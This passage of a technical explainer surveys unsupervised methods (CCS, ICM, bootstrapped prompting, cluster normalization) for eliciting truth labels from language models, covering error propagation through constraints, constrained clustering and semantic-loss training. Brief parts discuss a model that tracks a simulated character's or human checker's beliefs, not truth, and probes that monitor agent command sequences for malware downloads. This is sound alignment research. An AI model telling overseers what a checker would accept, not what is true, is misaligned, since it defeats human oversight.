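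Those groups probably contained just two opposite claims, and the rule works well for such pairs if there are no ties. It works less well for several rival answers, because if the most confident label is False, "at most one is True" allows either label on every other answer, so the rule doesn't determine their labels. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid this by starting from the answer with the highest truth score. Under both rules, one confident mistake can determine the labels of a whole group, which is especially risky in large groups, such as those in TruthfulQA.

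An error forced by a wrong constraint may also do more harm than one ICM makes on its own. Wen and colleagues compared prompting with ICM's labels to prompting with equally accurate labels that had random errors, and ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. A wrong constraint forces labels that contradict that understanding, so its errors are probably more like the random ones.

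### When to overrule the model

A better rule compares the probability that the constraint is wrong with the probability that the model is wrong. Suppose a constraint requires examples a and b to have different labels, but with probability e it is wrong and their correct labels are the same. The model labels both True, with confidence p in a and a lower confidence q in b. We assume these confidences are accurate and that errors in the two labels and the constraint are independent.

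The probability of each possible pair of correct labels is then proportional to a product of three terms:

- Both True: p · q · e
- a True and b False: p · (1 − q) · (1 − e)
- a False and b True: (1 − p) · q · (1 − e)
- Both False: (1 − p) · (1 − q) · e

Changing b to False gives a more probable pair than leaving both True if the second product is larger than the first. Both contain p, which cancels:

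(1 − q)(1 − e) > q · e

Multiplying out the left side gives 1 − q − e + qe, and subtracting qe from both sides leaves

q < 1 − e

So the method should relabel the example the model is less confident about only if that confidence is below 1 − e. The model's confidence in the other example affects only which of the two to relabel.

Take e = 0.1 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.8. Since 0.8 is below 0.9, b should become False.

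| Correct labels of a and b | Product | Probability | Errors if both stay True | Errors if b becomes False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.076 | 27% | 0 | 1 |
| True, False | 0.171 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| False, True | 0.036 | 13% | 1 | 2 |
| False, False | 0.001 | 0.4% | 2 | 1 |

Relabelling b reduces the expected number of errors from 0.74 to 0.52, but it makes the labels worse about two times in five. This happens in the first row, where the constraint is wrong, and in the third, where the constraint is right but the model is more confident about the example it mislabelled. If a quarter of such constraints were wrong, the threshold would fall to 0.75 and both labels should stay True.

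This rule finds the most probable pair of labels. Minimising the expected number of errors gives a slightly lower threshold for *b*, 0.86 in this example, because *a* might be the false one.

The rule is equivalent to a soft constraint with a penalty of ln((1 − e)/e) on the log-probability of the labels:

| Chance that the constraint is wrong | Overrule a label if confidence is below | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
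| 49% | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |

The first row is ICM's penalty at α = 50, which would suit constraints that are right barely more than half the time. The last row is a hard constraint, which is close to what the repair step imposes. A constraint that is right 90% or 99% of the time needs a penalty between these two. The comparison with ICM is rough, because changing one label also changes how well the model predicts the others.

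The thresholds are only as reliable as the model's confidences. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.95 confidence, a constraint with a 10% error rate should override its label, but the rule would keep the label.

### How far a wrong link reaches

When a constraint requires two examples to have the same label, or different labels, a method can infer one label from the other. An error can then spread through a chain of constrained examples.

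Suppose the first label in a chain is correct and each link is independently wrong with probability e. A label d links away is right if the number of wrong links before it is even, because two reversals cancel. Each link multiplies the difference between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong by 1 − 2e. That difference starts at 1, so after d links

P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵈ) / 2

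With e = 0.1, a label is right 90% of the time after one link, 82% after two, 66% after five and 55% after ten.

The arrangement of the links matters as much as their number. With 100 examples, 99 links can leave just two possible labellings. If the links form a chain and 1% of them are wrong, the label at the far end is right only 57% of the time. If every link instead connects directly to the same example, each inferred label is right 99% of the time. Both arrangements have 99 bits of informativeness.

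The errors wouldn't show up as conflicts in either arrangement. There is only one route between any two examples, so some labelling satisfies every link, however many are wrong. Detecting an error requires a loop. Adding a mistaken link "a differs from c" to the links "a differs from b" and "b differs from c" leaves no labelling that satisfies all three. As with a cycle in a ranking, the contradiction doesn't identify the bad link, and two wrong links in the same triangle would produce no contradiction.

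### Outvoting wrong links

With extra links, a majority vote can correct for wrong ones. If an example is linked to five others whose labels are correct, and each link is right 90% of the time, the vote gives the right label 99% of the time. Voting helps less over longer routes. A vote over three separate five-link routes is right 74% of the time, compared with 66% for one route.

Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues (2014), in *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements*, worked out how many links between examples it takes to recover every example's True or False label, up to a flip of all the labels. In their model, each link marks a pair of examples as "same" or "different" and is wrong with probability ε.

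If all the links are correct, they only need to connect all the examples into one group. Once some links are wrong, the number of links per example must also grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples.

Each example needs a majority of its own links to be right. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with five links each, and 10% of links are wrong. On average, about nine examples will have at least three wrong links, and a vote will mislabel them even if all their neighbours are right. With fifteen links each, the chance that any example has a majority of wrong links is only about 3%. A larger dataset is more likely to contain such an example, so each example needs more links.

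When all links are equally reliable, the best method chooses the labelling that breaks the fewest of them, which is a soft constraint with the same penalty for every link. Finding this labelling exactly is NP-hard in general, so Abbe and colleagues also analyse semidefinite programming, a faster method that solves a relaxed version of the problem. When the links are chosen at random and very noisy, this method needs at most about twice as many links as the best possible method.

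When the error rate is close to one half, the number of links needed per example is roughly

2 · ln(n) / (1 − 2ε)²

For 1,000 examples with 40% of links wrong, this comes to about 345 links per example. If 40% of the links were missing instead, about 12 would be enough. These results concern very large datasets, so the figures are only a guide. Still, leaving out a doubtful constraint is much better than imposing a wrong one, provided we can tell which constraints are doubtful.

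If two groups are internally well connected but share only one link, and that link is wrong, every label in one group will be reversed relative to the other. Several links between the groups protect against this.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. A program that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as mutually exclusive will repeat the mistake wherever the two appear, and adding more links from the same program won't outweigh the error. The same is true of an entailment with a standard exception, such as the rule that birds fly.

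### Weighting constraints by confidence

Researchers have tested these choices directly in constrained clustering. Clustering sorts examples into groups by similarity. The usual method, k-means, repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest group centre, then moves each centre to the middle of its group. "Must-link" constraints require two examples to be in the same group, and "cannot-link" constraints require them to be in different groups. With two groups, these constraints are the same as the links above.

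In *An algorithm for clustering with confidence-based must-link and cannot-link constraints*, Baumann and Hochbaum (2022) let each constraint be hard or soft, and weight each soft one by how likely it is to be right. One application is in astronomy, where experts judge with varying confidence whether objects in different telescope images are the same body.

Many earlier methods with nominally soft constraints set the penalties so high that they broke a constraint only when they could not satisfy all of them. This gives no protection against a wrong constraint. Baumann and Hochbaum found that giving each constraint its own weight was especially useful when many of the constraints were wrong.

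### Correct constraints can lower accuracy too

Constraints can do harm even when they are all correct. In *Measuring Constraint-Set Utility for Partitional Clustering Algorithms*, Davidson, Wagstaff and Basu (2006) drew random pairs from four labelled datasets and used the true labels to decide whether each pair belonged together. They made 1,000 sets of 25 constraints for each dataset and tested four versions of k-means, with and without the constraints, from the same starting point.

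The table shows how often the constraints lowered accuracy. Methods that learn distances change their similarity measure so that must-linked examples become closer and cannot-linked ones move apart.

| Method | Glass | Ionosphere | Iris | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | 28% | 26% | 29% | 38% |
| Soft constraints | 1% | 77% | 19% | 34% |
| Learned distances | 11% | 0% | 36% | 87% |
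| Soft constraints and learned distances | 0% | 77% | 36% | 74% |

Averages had hidden this effect because the gains were often larger than the losses. On Iris, hard constraints raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 87.8%, even though 29% of the constraint sets lowered accuracy. Accuracy here is the Rand index, the share of pairs of examples that the clustering correctly groups together or separates. Someone with a single set of constraints can't rely on the average. Wagstaff, Basu and Davidson also stress, in *When is Constrained Clustering Beneficial, and Why?*, how much the benefit varies between sets of the same size.

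Soft constraints weren't consistently safer. On Ionosphere they lowered accuracy three times as often as hard constraints did, although average accuracy barely changed in either case.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the harm to how the constraints interact with the algorithm, and propose two measures to predict it. The first, informativeness, is the share of constraints that the algorithm's answer would break if it ran without them. A constraint that the algorithm would satisfy anyway adds little. The second, coherence, measures whether must-links and cannot-links conflict in the same region of the data. A must-link and a cannot-link that are nearby and parallel are incoherent, because one implies that points in that region should be close and the other that they should be far apart.

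An experiment with photographs of faces makes the cause easier to see. The task was to separate 215 images of men from 56 of women. The method that combined soft constraints with learned distances scored 51.9% without constraints, and between 49.9% and 66.3% in trials that each used only two constraints.

In the sets that helped most, the must-link constraint joined faces turned in different directions and the cannot-link constraint separated faces turned in similar directions, which indicated that direction was irrelevant. In the harmful sets, the must-link constraint joined faces turned in similar directions and the cannot-link constraint separated faces turned in different ones. Those constraints were just as correct, but they made the method more likely to group the images by direction.

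The same could happen in a labelling task. If every pair of rival answers contains a long one and a short one, labelling by length satisfies the constraint just as well as labelling by truth. Pairs of answers with similar lengths would be more useful, and choosing them doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

Selecting constraints by coherence gave small improvements. Discarding the less coherent half of the constraint sets raised the distance-learning method's average accuracy on Wine from 91.3% to 93.3%, which only matched its accuracy without constraints. *Limitations of Using Constraint Set Utility in Semi-Supervised Clustering*, a later comparison by Van Craenendonck and Blockeel, again found that the performance of such algorithms varied significantly with the data and constraints.

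### Training a model to respect constraints

The methods so far change labels after a model has produced its judgements. Another approach is to train the model so that its judgements break fewer constraints. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) does this with a semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a constraint holds.

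To compute it, they ask the model whether each statement is true and read off the probability of "yes". They then treat the statements as independent and add up the probabilities of all the labellings that satisfy the constraint. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of this work, uses the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. With probabilities p for "flower" and q for "mortal", three of the four labellings satisfy the rule, and the loss is

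−ln[pq + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = −ln[1 − p(1 − q)]

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the loss is 0.78. Raising q to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09, but lowering p to 0.1 reduces it to 0.06. A model can therefore satisfy the rule by labelling "a daffodil is a flower" False. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues include the premise's known truth value in the constraint. If the premise is known to be true, the constraint allows only the labelling with both statements True, and the loss becomes −ln(pq).

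For a statement and its negation, the loss is −ln[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]. Unlike the consistency loss in CCS, it penalises a model that gives both statements a probability of 0.5, because two independent coin flips would break the constraint half the time. The loss therefore encourages both consistency and confidence, but only because it treats the statements as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can bias what the model learns.

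The loss is soft because the model can still break a constraint, but it grows without limit as the probability of satisfying the constraint approaches zero. A wrong rule can therefore have a strong effect on training. To allow for an error rate e, as in the rule for overruling the model, one could replace the probability S that the constraint holds with (1 − e)S + e(1 − S). With e = 0.1, this would cap the loss at about 2.3. Calanzone and colleagues instead assume that their rules are correct, and warn that training on incorrect ones can damage consistency and fluency. Such damage could spread further than the damage from a bad repair, because training changes the model itself and not just a few labels.

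The first experiment used the facts and implications from BeliefBank and a small question-answering model, Macaw-Large. Ordinary training on a limited set of facts made the model label nearly everything False, because about 90% of the facts were false, and its F1 on the test facts was 0.03. Training on the same facts with the semantic loss gave an F1 of 0.96. It also raised the share of implications that the model satisfied, among those whose premise it labelled True, from 0.83 before training to 0.99, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD, which uses a solver to repair the labels. With 75% of the available facts, ordinary training did just as well, so the constraints helped mainly when facts were scarce.

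The next experiment tested whether learning one relation improves others. The researchers trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on negation alone, on implications with known premises, or on both together. These are the results on facts not used in training:

| Training | Facts correct (F1) | Negation respected | Implication respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
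| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Training on one relation made the model worse at the other. After training on implications, the model gave 99% of statements the same label as their negations. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not", since none of its training constraints involved negated statements. After training on negation, when it accepted the premise of an implication, it rarely accepted the conclusion.

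Negation training didn't work very well even on negation, where random guessing would score 0.5. According to the paper's text, the training improved factual accuracy, but the paper's table shows a fall from 0.27 to 0.22. Negation training was the only version that used no known facts, so it is the closest to unsupervised labelling.

However, negation training had some positive transfer to reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird". The share of these that the model satisfied rose from 0.48 to 0.68.

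Training on both relations avoided the worst failures, but results for implication and factual accuracy were somewhat worse. General language ability also declined a little. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62, compared with 117 after ordinary training on facts.

The benefits carried over only partly to other data. After training on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, the model was tested on 432 narrower ones. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on implications and from 0.26 to 0.42 on negations, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on reversed implications. On EntailmentBank, a set of multi-step scientific arguments, training on implications improved consistency, while training on negation alone didn't help and sometimes hurt. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the relations that the final task will need, or on all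 of them together if it is unclear which it will need.

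## Wrong labellings that satisfy every constraint

A labelling can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong, even if all the constraints are correct. Penalties and repairs can't fix these errors because they only act on violated constraints.

Take three statements:

- a: It rained in Lisbon yesterday.
- b: It did not rain in Lisbon yesterday.
- c: It rained somewhere in Portugal yesterday.

Suppose a is "It rained in Lisbon yesterday", b is "It did not rain in Lisbon yesterday" and c is "It rained in Portugal yesterday". Exactly one of a and b is True, and a entails c. Three labellings of (a, b, c) satisfy these constraints: (True, False, True) if it rained in Lisbon, (False, True, True) if it rained only elsewhere in Portugal, and (False, True, False) if it rained nowhere in Portugal. All three are possible, so identifying the correct one requires information about yesterday's weather.

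A possible world, in philosophy, is a complete way things could have been. A logical constraint is valid if it holds in every possible world. Suppose we label every statement by whether it is true in one possible world. If this labelling broke a constraint, the constraint would fail in that world and so wouldn't be valid. Every possible world therefore provides a labelling that satisfies every valid constraint, so adding more valid constraints can't single out the actual world.

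A complete set of logical constraints would leave only the correct labels for GSM8K's solutions, because mathematical facts such as 17 × 3 = 51 hold in every possible world. But enforcing that set would mean doing the arithmetic. A labelling that marks only a wrong answer as correct still satisfies the simpler rule that two different answers can't both be right.

### Characters with consistent beliefs

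A labelling can also describe what somebody believes. A person who thinks all the Moon landings were staged will label "Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon" False, its negation True and "someone has walked on the Moon" False. These labels are consistent, and the first two can only change together.

Language models learn to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so it helps them to represent what a given writer believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs associated with political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. If a person's or group's beliefs are consistent, labelling statements by those beliefs satisfies negation, exclusivity and entailment just as well as labelling them by truth. These labellings are more worrying than the arbitrary ones covered by the two theorems about the CCS loss because, unlike most of those, they help a model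 predict text.

### Three experiments with distractors

Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the prompts and checked what unsupervised probes then learned. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means clustering, each with 50 random seeds. They mainly used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but also T5-11B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. Supervised probes still worked well in all the experiments, so the competing features hadn't erased the correct answers from the activations.

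**Random words.** In the earlier experiment, film review prompts ended with "Banana" or "Shed". The unsupervised methods identified sentiment well with ordinary prompts, but the added words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on its starting point, and a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

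In one experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by Alice's opinion of whether it was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the actual sentiment. CCS's results no longer varied much with its starting point. The instruction-trained model was harder to mislead, and gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

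**An implied opinion.** The third experiment used the topic questions from DBpedia. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then had to classify a new text that Alice had not yet answered. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

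The probes may not have found anything like Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when the prompt states her opinion, a probe can succeed by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the answer word at the end. They also tried political statements associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS could find a group's views, but mostly got inaccurate and inconsistent probes.

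*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the experiments on other models, with mixed results. On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion reduced CCS to 56% accuracy, but only a few probes had switched to predicting her opinion. The result with her implied opinion did not replicate on any of the three models tested. There is therefore strong evidence that a prominent feature can displace truth, but still little evidence that simulated beliefs do so.

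An instruction can also change the result without adding a distractor. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from Chinchilla when the prompt said to interpret questions literally. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on another set of tricky claims. CCS accuracy rose from 66% to 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, while a supervised probe was 81% accurate with or without that instruction. The information was therefore there in both cases, and the wording affected how easily CCS found it, not whether the model worked out the literal answer.

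### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, has three steps:

1. Average the activations of the two members of each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs into clusters with similar averages.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector within each cluster, instead of over the whole dataset.

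In the random-word experiment, this removes the combination of random word and answer word, which ordinary normalisation leaves in place. Every "positive" statement in the "Banana" cluster has the same value for that combination, so subtracting the cluster's average cancels it. Truth is not cancelled, because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

These are the accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

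| Method | Random words | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | 85% |

The method relies on the pair averages containing no information about the answer. One member of each pair is true and the other false, so averaging should cancel truth itself. But the average still contains information about the review, whose sentiment determines the answer. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" statement would be true in one cluster and false in the other, and normalisation would remove the signal the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues found that the assumption seemed to hold in practice, but suggested investigating it further.

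Cluster normalization has done less well in later tests. Canavan and colleagues tried it on GSM8K prompts that mentioned a professor's answer, and it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. A likely reason is that the professor's answer was a different number in each prompt. The relevant feature was which solution the number agreed with, and prompts that share such a relation needn't have similar activations. The method also made no difference in the test with literal instructions, and Laurito and colleagues state that it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model is simulating.

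### Would stricter consistency help?

Negation is a weak test, and a future method might require much more. Entailments between reviews and their summaries, for example, would probably rule out labelling by "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues accept that additional properties could exclude such trivial distractors, but object that a simulated character's beliefs can have these properties too. A method needs a property that the model's own beliefs have and that the beliefs of other agents, even very knowledgeable ones, lack. Farquhar and colleagues looked for one without success, though they thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently.

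In 2023 they put the probability that CCS would not directly help with aligning AI systems at over 95%, and the same probability for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general at 70%. The gap is sensible, since most of the experimental evidence concerned CCS and simpler methods, and the case against future methods rests mainly on the argument about simulation.

Collin Burns, who led the CCS paper, was more hopeful. He suggested that perhaps only a few features in a model satisfy the constraints, in which case people could list them and check each one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that models can represent very many features, and that features representing other people's beliefs are useful to a model. Checking is also difficult because several candidates may look equally plausible.

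Both sides may be right about different cases. On simple datasets, such as Schouten and Bloem's statements about cities, only a few directions in activation space seem to stand out. But a character may stand out only under a particular prompt, so a short list from one prompt may omit some candidates, even the model's own best estimate.

### Whether predictability can choose

In response to this criticism, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges that many prominent features can satisfy logical constraints, and presents mutual predictability as the way to choose among them.

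Scoring labels by mutual predictability is a real improvement on CCS, as ICM's results show, but a character's beliefs also predict each other. Suppose a set of 100 film reviews also states Alice's opinion of each film. If the labels follow the true sentiment, suppose the model predicts each one from the others with probability 0.95. If they follow Alice's opinion, the probability might be 0.99, because the model only has to copy a word from the prompt. Mutual predictability, the sum of the base-2 log probabilities, is then about −7.4 for the correct labels and −1.4 for Alice's. ICM would score Alice's labels higher, and they would violate none of the constraints.

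The paper tested the limits of this approach with a preference for poems about the sun. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. They defined that poem as the better one, but the prompt only asked Llama 70B which poem was better.

The task is impossible by design, so failing to beat chance on it isn't a weakness specific to ICM. The failure does show what kind of labelling ICM finds. Labelling the sun poem as the winner every time might well score highly, because a model shown a hundred such comparisons could learn the pattern. But the search starts from about eight random labels and the model's existing idea of a good poem, and neither favours the sun poem.

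Whether predictability favours truth depends on the alternatives. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors that could have been generated for that problem. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

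A model with 86 million parameters favoured correct solutions over ones with random errors, but not over ones with consistent errors. It gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution, where the correct share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The smaller models also showed no preference for truth over random errors on the main dataset, partly because they spread probability over solutions that never occurred.

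Unlike the training text in this experiment, ordinary training text doesn't contain every falsehood exactly as often as the truth. Correct statements usually appear more often, though a popular misconception can be at least as common as the truth. This fits Qiu and colleagues' view that pretraining provides the supervision missing from methods like ICM. They describe the search itself as unsupervised but the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

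Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematical problems, and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it assessed them one at a time. But the honest solutions raised each other's probability more, so a measure based on coherence favoured them. The deceptive solutions probably contained unrelated errors, like the random errors in Krestnikov's data. Solutions that all relied on the same false theorem would be a harder test.

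### Datasets where something is more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues provide the best test so far of whether a model's expectations select the true labelling. They used bootstrapped prompting rather than ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found it about as accurate with much less compute. Like ICM, bootstrapped prompting relies on labels predicting one another, but it doesn't compute ICM's score or repair conflicts, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

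They also tested CCS, PCA and "easy-to-hard" probes. The easy-to-hard probes learn from correct labels on a much easier task, in this case judging whether one number is larger than another.

**Added features.** The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect GSM8K solution and asked Llama 3.1 8B which was more correct. One version of the prompt included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The size of the effect seems to depend on how important the feature is to the model, and an expert's opinion is normally good evidence.

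**Political leaning.** LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In this experiment, the labels for factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. Every method found political leaning when the prompt was about leaning. When the prompt was about factual correctness, all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with leaning than with correctness. Part of the difficulty may be that a model of this size doesn't encode whether an obscure campaign claim is true.

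A similar test used comments from news sites. The methods were asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but most produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched explicitness more closely. The method closest to ICM therefore passed one of these two tests and failed the other.

**Imbalanced training sets.** On GSM8K, the researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution was correct, as expected from the earlier argument about normalisation. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well as on balanced data or better, although they should have done worse by the same argument.

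Imbalance was more harmful in a realistic security task. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands by an AI agent that either did only its assigned job or also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.87 even though it was trained on comparisons between numbers. The same kind of probe scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

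**Questions without an answer.** The last test used the mixture of GSM8K solutions and political opinions, with the 70-billion-parameter model. To measure how much surer a method was about the mathematics than about the politics, the researchers computed its relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) ÷ [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the truth scores for the mathematical and political examples, Var is their variance and μ their average. Three invented cases show how the measure works:

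| Scores for mathematics | Scores for politics | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Close to +1 (variance 0.04) | Close to −1 (variance 0.04) | 2% |

The first case is ideal. In the second, the method assigns labels with the same confidence on politics as on arithmetic. In the third, it only separates the two subjects from each other.

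Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in a blog post that some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting had labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Someone who is good at arithmetic and has liberal opinions would give the same labels as bootstrapped prompting, and those labels satisfy every constraint one could reasonably impose.

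The researchers also tried ensembling, which combines 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them track the truth. They weighted each probe either by whether it agreed with the rest of the ensemble or by how well it compared numbers. Separately, they trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels. Both approaches helped in some cases. PCA ensembles, for instance, did not follow political leaning on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity in the news comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges.

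### What can separate the survivors

A few labels known to be correct can rule out many wrong labellings, if those labellings are wrong on examples that people can check. Suppose 1,000 wrong labellings satisfy the constraints, and each is wrong on a share d of the checkable examples. If people correctly label k of these examples, chosen at random, the expected number of wrong labellings left is 1,000 × (1 − d)ᵏ. The table gives the number of labels needed to bring this below 0.05.

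| Share of checkable examples that each labelling gets wrong | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 20% | 45 |
| 5% | 194 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

Choosing examples on which the candidates disagree is more efficient. If each label could rule out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels would be enough to narrow 1,000 candidates down to one.

The last row is the difficult case for tasks beyond human ability. A model might represent what a careful human checker would conclude, which would match the truth on everything people can check. It would differ only on harder questions, where nobody has a trusted label. Training on easy examples works if the model generalises from them to the truth rather than to the checker's opinion, but nobody can tell from the labels which it does.

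**Known base rates.** Someone may know roughly what share of the examples is true without knowing which ones. If exactly 90 of 100 examples are True, about 1.7 × 10¹³ labellings remain, so knowing the base rate provides 56 bits. If exactly 50 are True, it provides fewer than 4. An uneven base rate also rules out the flipped labelling, which in the first example would have only 10 True labels. But labelling by any equally common feature also matches the base rate. If half the statements are true and half are left-wing, labelling by political leaning gives the right share of True labels. And if every statement appears with its negation, half the labels must be True, so only a base rate for the original statements is informative.

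An observation from outside the set of statements rules out every possible world in which it is false, and the constraints can then determine other labels. If a reliable rain gauge in Lisbon was dry yesterday, a is False and b is True. Statement c is still undecided, but a report of rain in Porto would make it True. For other tasks, the observation might come from running a program, repeating an experiment or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

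Forecasts are especially useful because they can separate candidates that agree on everything people knew when they wrote the training text. A character who shares a common misconception will sometimes predict the wrong outcome. Two candidates that make the same predictions remain indistinguishable until someone finds a question on which they differ and can check the answer.
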